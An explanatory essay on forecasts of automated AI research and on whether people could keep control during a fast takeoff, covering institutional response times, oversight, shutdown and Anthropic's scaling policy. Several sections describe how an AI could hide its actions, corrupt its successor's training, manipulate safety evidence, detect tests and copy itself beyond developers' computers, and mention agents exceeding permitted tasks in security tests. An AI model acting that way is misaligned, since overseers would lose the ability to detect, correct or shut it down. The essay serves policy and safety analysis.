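The AI Futures Project made one of the largest recent changes to a forecast of when AI will automate AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 covered a harder milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. All the contributors now thought that AI would probably reach it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029.

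The contributors also gave AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They therefore think it quite possible that AI will take less than a year to go from matching the best AI researchers to surpassing experts in nearly every field.

Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. A company whose research is already faster should reach full automation sooner. But predicting the date from the current speed-up requires a model of how quickly AI will become able to do the remaining tasks, and there is much less evidence about its judgement than about its coding. The size of the revision also shows how sensitive such forecasts are to a few new measurements.

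Other forecasts are less extreme. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey on the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

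For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about their predictions and the reasons behind them. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. They found participants through publications on the subject, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants.

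Twenty of the 25 participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first helps people write code, then does parts of the research under their direction, and finally carries out whole research projects. One participant expected that people would then become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies were in the middle of this path by mid-2026.

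Participants disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at the leading companies generally took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers had seen unreleased models and knew how their employers used them. But people who expect AI to transform the world may be more likely to join such companies, and to believe that their own work will bring about that transformation. Academics have less reason to exaggerate, but they have to judge from older public models.

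The study can't show how common either view is among AI researchers. The team invited 182 people, and only one in seven agreed to take part, presumably including many with a particular interest in the subject. Field and colleagues also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human help. Someone could expect this without expecting progress to keep accelerating, because exponential growth can have a constant doubling time.

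The interviews also took place before most of the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI measured, so some participants may have changed their minds since. People outside the companies may find it harder to update their views. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about who would get to use models that can substantially speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for their own use, and only four expected a public release. If the ten are right, academics and governments will have to judge the pace of research from out-of-date models, unless companies let outsiders measure it.

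## When would it be too late to keep control?

Once AI is slightly better than people at AI research, people lose control only if the systems get beyond human oversight before anyone can finish responding. People have to notice the danger, decide what to do and then do it. They can do part of this work in advance, which gives them a head start. It is too late if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act > head start + length of takeoff

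For the question of control, the takeoff ends when people can no longer detect or correct what AI systems are doing. That could happen long before they are vastly superhuman, since a system might only need to be good at hiding its actions or at copying itself to computers that its developers don't control.

### Response times so far

Companies can act fastest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, with a published history of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Five weeks after completely rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company published a revision that clarified points readers had raised. New safeguards take longer. In an October 2024 update, Anthropic described planned protections against misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. In the same update, it extended the interval between rounds of safety tests from three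 months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A six-week takeoff could start and finish between two such rounds.

Legislatures are slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements taking effect later. In September 2025, California's governor signed a transparency law for leading AI developers, less than nine months after a state senator introduced the bill. But the same senator had introduced an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, nearly 20 months before the signing.

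International agreements can take even longer. The Council of Europe began negotiating a convention on AI in 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. The table shows whether people would complete each response in time if they started it on the day the takeoff began.

| Response | Time taken | Takeoff of six weeks | Takeoff of one year | Takeoff of five years |
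|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small revision of Anthropic's policy | 5 weeks | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| New safeguards at Anthropic | 7 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's transparency law | 9 to 20 months | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Council of Europe's convention on AI | More than 2 years | No | No | Yes |
| EU's AI Act | 39 months | No | No | Yes |
| Binding UN rules on autonomous weapons | More than 12 years so far | No | No | No |

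Nobody treated any of these as an emergency. Governments can move much faster when they agree that there is one, as in early 2020, when many closed schools and borders within weeks. Without that agreement, a law that took as long as the AI Act would be ready by the end of a one-year takeoff only if work on it began 27 months before the takeoff started. If AI became slightly superhuman at the end of 2027, legislators would have had to begin by September 2025.

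An AI system can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but nobody can train and test a new model that quickly. Some people nevertheless expect a takeoff too fast for any human response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that the timeline for innovation will shrink from months to "literally seconds".

A slow institution can still succeed in a fast takeoff if someone else gives it more time. A company can stop a training run in minutes. If every leading company stopped for 27 months, a legislature could finish a law like the AI Act during a takeoff that would otherwise have lasted a year. Whether it is too late to keep control therefore depends mostly on someone noticing in time and being able and willing to stop.

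### How oversight could fail

Problems get harder to notice as AI does more of the research. Suppose a laboratory's staff can check all of its work today. If the work grows sixteenfold and the staff stays the same size, they can check about 6 per cent of it. They may also lose the expertise to judge it. The laboratory could have AI systems check each other's work, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

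People may also be checking systems that an earlier AI has corrupted. An AI that selects training data, writes training code and grades tests could use any of these jobs to pass its own aims on to the next model. It could also manipulate the evidence people use to decide whether that model is safe. In its policy, Anthropic says that serious sabotage by AI in the near term is most likely to happen at AI companies.

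Developers could lose control without any AI planning it. Anthropic describes a future in which today's rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended, become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. If a fault appeared in one task in 10,000 and became twice as common with every generation, it would appear in about one task in ten after ten generations. But developers also test and correct each generation, so faults could equally become rarer, though the danger is greatest for faults that the tests miss.

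A company that discovers corruption in a model can go back to an older model it trusts and retrain the later ones, so corruption is permanent only if nobody finds it. Anthropic therefore plans to keep records of all critical work on its models and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. The plan is weaker if the system searching the records has the same fault. Anthropic recognises this, and recommends that once AI can automate research, any analysis of the threat from AI should allow that AI systems may have manipulated much of the evidence.

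### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

Weaker systems have already failed in ways that people could study. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published reports about AI agents that had gone beyond their permitted tasks during security tests. These incidents are evidence that isolation and monitoring can fail, but that people can still discover and report what happened.

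Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that such lessons will be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Before AI can overpower people, developers can watch a system fail, repair it and try again. Afterwards, "failure kills the observer", as a defender of the book puts it in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. The commenter argues that gradual progress does not change the problem, because however slowly AI improves, developers must at some point rely on methods they have tested only on systems too weak to defeat them.

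Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings more money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold. It also objects that their book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely.

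Another critic, Clara Collier, writes in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that roughly the first two thirds of the book comes from ideas its supporters developed mostly between 2005 and 2008, and she contrasts this with how much has happened since. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book, answering that its warning is about an AI system capable of taking over the world. People might learn something from a weaker system that tried and failed, it argues, but that would not be the system in the book's title. One reader replied that the real disagreement is whether gradual progress gives people more than one try.

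Gradual progress does give developers many chances to use weaker models to *predict* how a stronger one will behave before they train it, and then to check. If these predictions held for ten generations of models, developers would have some reason to trust their prediction for the eleventh. But a model that can defeat its operators may have a reason to misbehave that no earlier model had. Developers can try to test for this by making a weaker model believe that it could get away with misbehaving. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the test, and Anthropic expects AI to become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

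The length of the takeoff matters too. If each generation takes three months, developers get about 20 chances to check their predictions in five years but only four in one year. Each step in the shorter takeoff is also larger, so a correct prediction about one model is weaker evidence about the next. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard it is to give AI the right aims, and whether a system with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

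### Would safety research speed up as much?

If millions of AIs can do research to improve AI, they can also help people look for ways to control it, as Claude agents have already done in a small experiment.

Ord still expects self-improvement to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. It could speed up progress in AI capabilities much more than technical safety research, a company's deliberations or society's understanding. Safety research depends more than capabilities research on questions that a computer can't easily score, such as whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched.

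Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast. It speeds up half of safety research by as much, but the other half still takes people as long as before. By Amdahl's law, safety research overall becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Safety work that would have taken three years takes 20 months. In those 20 months, capability research makes as much progress as it would have made in more than 16 years at its old pace.

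Companies can partly control this gap by deciding how to use their AI researchers. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson asked AI companies to commit to using their abundant AI labour to reduce risks rather than increase capabilities. If a company moved all its AI researchers to safety for a year, its capability research would stop and safety research could catch up. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage this with tax incentives, prizes and access to compute.

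More AI labour helps less if nobody can trust the results. If an AI claims to have made training faster, a person can run the code and time it, but if it claims to have made the next model safe, a mistake may show only after the model is in use. People could start by giving AI the safety research they can check, such as finding security flaws or building tests. This would probably help in a takeoff lasting several years, but much less in one lasting weeks, when people would have to accept most results unchecked.

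Even a correct solution can arrive too late if putting it into use takes slow work outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, AI could carry out both attack and defence quickly, although organisations may still be slow to install patches.

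### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI that is better than people at AI research might still be worse at other things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter for the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. A system could keep getting better at making AI more efficient without getting much better at running a company or planning a political campaign.

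Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles twice in one year and four times in the next. If each doubling adds 10 points to the score on a test of broad capabilities in the first year but only 4 in the second, the score rises by 20 points and then by 16. Broad capabilities improve more slowly in the second year even though efficiency improves faster.

Cunningham and colleagues express this with an extra term in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

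total feedback + change in passthrough > 1

Total feedback is the percentage by which further improvements to algorithms speed up when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Passthrough is the percentage by which broad capabilities improve with the same rise, and the change in passthrough is the percentage by which passthrough itself rises or falls. If total feedback is 1.3, efficiency accelerates. If passthrough falls by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, total feedback plus the change in passthrough is 1.1, and broad capabilities accelerate too. If passthrough falls by 0.4 per cent instead, the sum is 0.9 and the growth of broad capabilities slows down.

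Passthrough could fall because AI needs data that are hard to get, such as reliable judgements of whether a business strategy was wise. If this kept the acceleration narrow, society would have more time to respond than the pace of AI research suggests.

But a narrow acceleration could turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while trying to raise its test scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. This could quickly improve AI in fields where data are scarce. Anthropic also expects the skills needed for automated AI research to transfer to the rest of science.

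People may lose control of an AI even if it lacks broad capabilities. To corrupt its successor, a system would mainly need to understand how companies train and test AI, which is what a superhuman AI researcher would be best at. Being weak at politics or robotics would make the system less able to take over the world, but would not necessarily stop it from escaping oversight or building a successor without those weaknesses. Narrow abilities are therefore a better reason to expect AI to affect the economy slowly than to expect people to keep control of the research.

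### Switching the systems off

AI runs on chips in data centres, and people can cut the power. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, so that stopping a dangerous project would not mean shutting down everything else in the same building. They also suggest running some tests and AI research systems on networks with no outside connection.

Politics can limit the supply of new chips too. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 data centre projects in the United States were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. But a software intelligence explosion would not need new data centres. Blocking them would slow it only if research ran short of compute, whereas switching off existing chips would slow it in any case.

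A shutdown works only while the developer knows where the system is running. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable AI systems might keep operating outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. A thief could also copy a model and run it elsewhere, which is why Davidson wanted companies to have security strong enough to resist attacks by governments before AI greatly speeds up research. If copies are already running in several countries, one company can no longer shut them all down.

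Shutting AI down also becomes more disruptive as more people and businesses depend on it, so those in charge may hesitate when the evidence is unclear. The off switch is a good reason to think it would not be too late to keep control on the first day of a takeoff, but it is a weaker reason by the last day, after the systems have had time to spread.

### Would anyone recognise the moment?

Anthropic has two tests for whether AI has automated AI research. The first is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so progress at twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth in the same time.

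Anthropic has found it hard to tell how close it is to its AI research threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in its earlier policy, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. METR later estimated that the company's speed-up was close to twofold, with a margin of error that included values above and below two.

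Davidson had proposed two similar warning signs in 2023. Companies without adequate protection would pause if AI made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 pace, in less than 18 months. They would also pause if AI could complete a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own. Davidson added the second sign because a measure of past progress would come too late if the acceleration was sudden.

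Any measure of pace has that weakness. If research suddenly became ten times as fast, three years of progress would take less than four months. The first sign would appear quickly, but AI would already be three years further ahead by then. A company could get an earlier warning by measuring progress over a few weeks instead, but it would also get more false alarms, because a single good idea or a change in the tests could look like an acceleration over such a short period.

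A company could set its threshold for stopping well below the level of AI it fears, so that it doesn't have to identify the exact moment when AI becomes slightly superhuman. It would have to accept some unnecessary pauses, though if it stops too often, it may lose its lead and its staff may stop taking the warnings seriously. It also needs a rough idea of how much faster AI could become before the next measurement, and a willingness to stop on uncertain evidence.

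### Would a company stop on its own?

In an earlier policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes a commitment to pause. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one person recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

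The company dropped this promise in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause. It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. In April 2026 it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

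In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. The company thinks it would be good for the world to have this option, but the systems for checking such a pause do not yet exist. Several companies in several countries would need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic notes that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and says there is not that much time now.

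Anthropic accepts that it could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would achieve much less and would mainly change which company is in front. This argument is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a company six months ahead could stop for almost six months and still be in front. But Davidson points out that rivals can roughly predict each other's compute, while software progress is very hard to observe. During a software intelligence explosion, a company might not know whether it was months or days ahead.

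A company that was sure its next model would escape its control would have a strong reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. But a company that put the risk at 5 per cent and believed its nearest rival was more careless could continue in good faith, and the rival could reason in the same way. The history of Anthropic's promise suggests that voluntary commitments are most likely to weaken when keeping them would put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals, which is also when they would matter most.

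### Preparing before the takeoff

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. If a law already specifies when companies must slow down, governments would need far less time to decide. Legislators could spend three years writing the law before the explosion starts, and an agency could then apply it within weeks.

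Chan and colleagues think governments first need to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them, so outsiders could miss the start of an explosion. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify what to measure. The rules they examined include California's transparency law, a similar law in New York and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

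They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how companies divide their research spending between human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. Companies would also report how they supervise AI systems in important research decisions and what goes wrong. Independent experts could test AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

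Governments also need ways to control the pace. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could make further development depend on adequate safety measures, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Ord lists similar options, including a monthly speed limit, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. If a speed limit lengthened the takeoff by stretching one year of progress over five, most of the responses in the table would have time to finish. But it would work only if regulators could measure capabilities reliably and rivals abroad followed similar limits.

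To make agreements between countries possible, Chan and colleagues recommend researching how to verify them, sharing information about incidents, and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games. They also propose making emergency plans for a loss of control and using AI carefully in government, so that officials can respond faster.

These powers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours, and that delaying AI would also delay its benefits, such as new medicines. Legislators can deal with some of these problems by deciding beforehand who may order a pause, on what evidence and for how long. They would have much less time to do so once a takeoff had begun.
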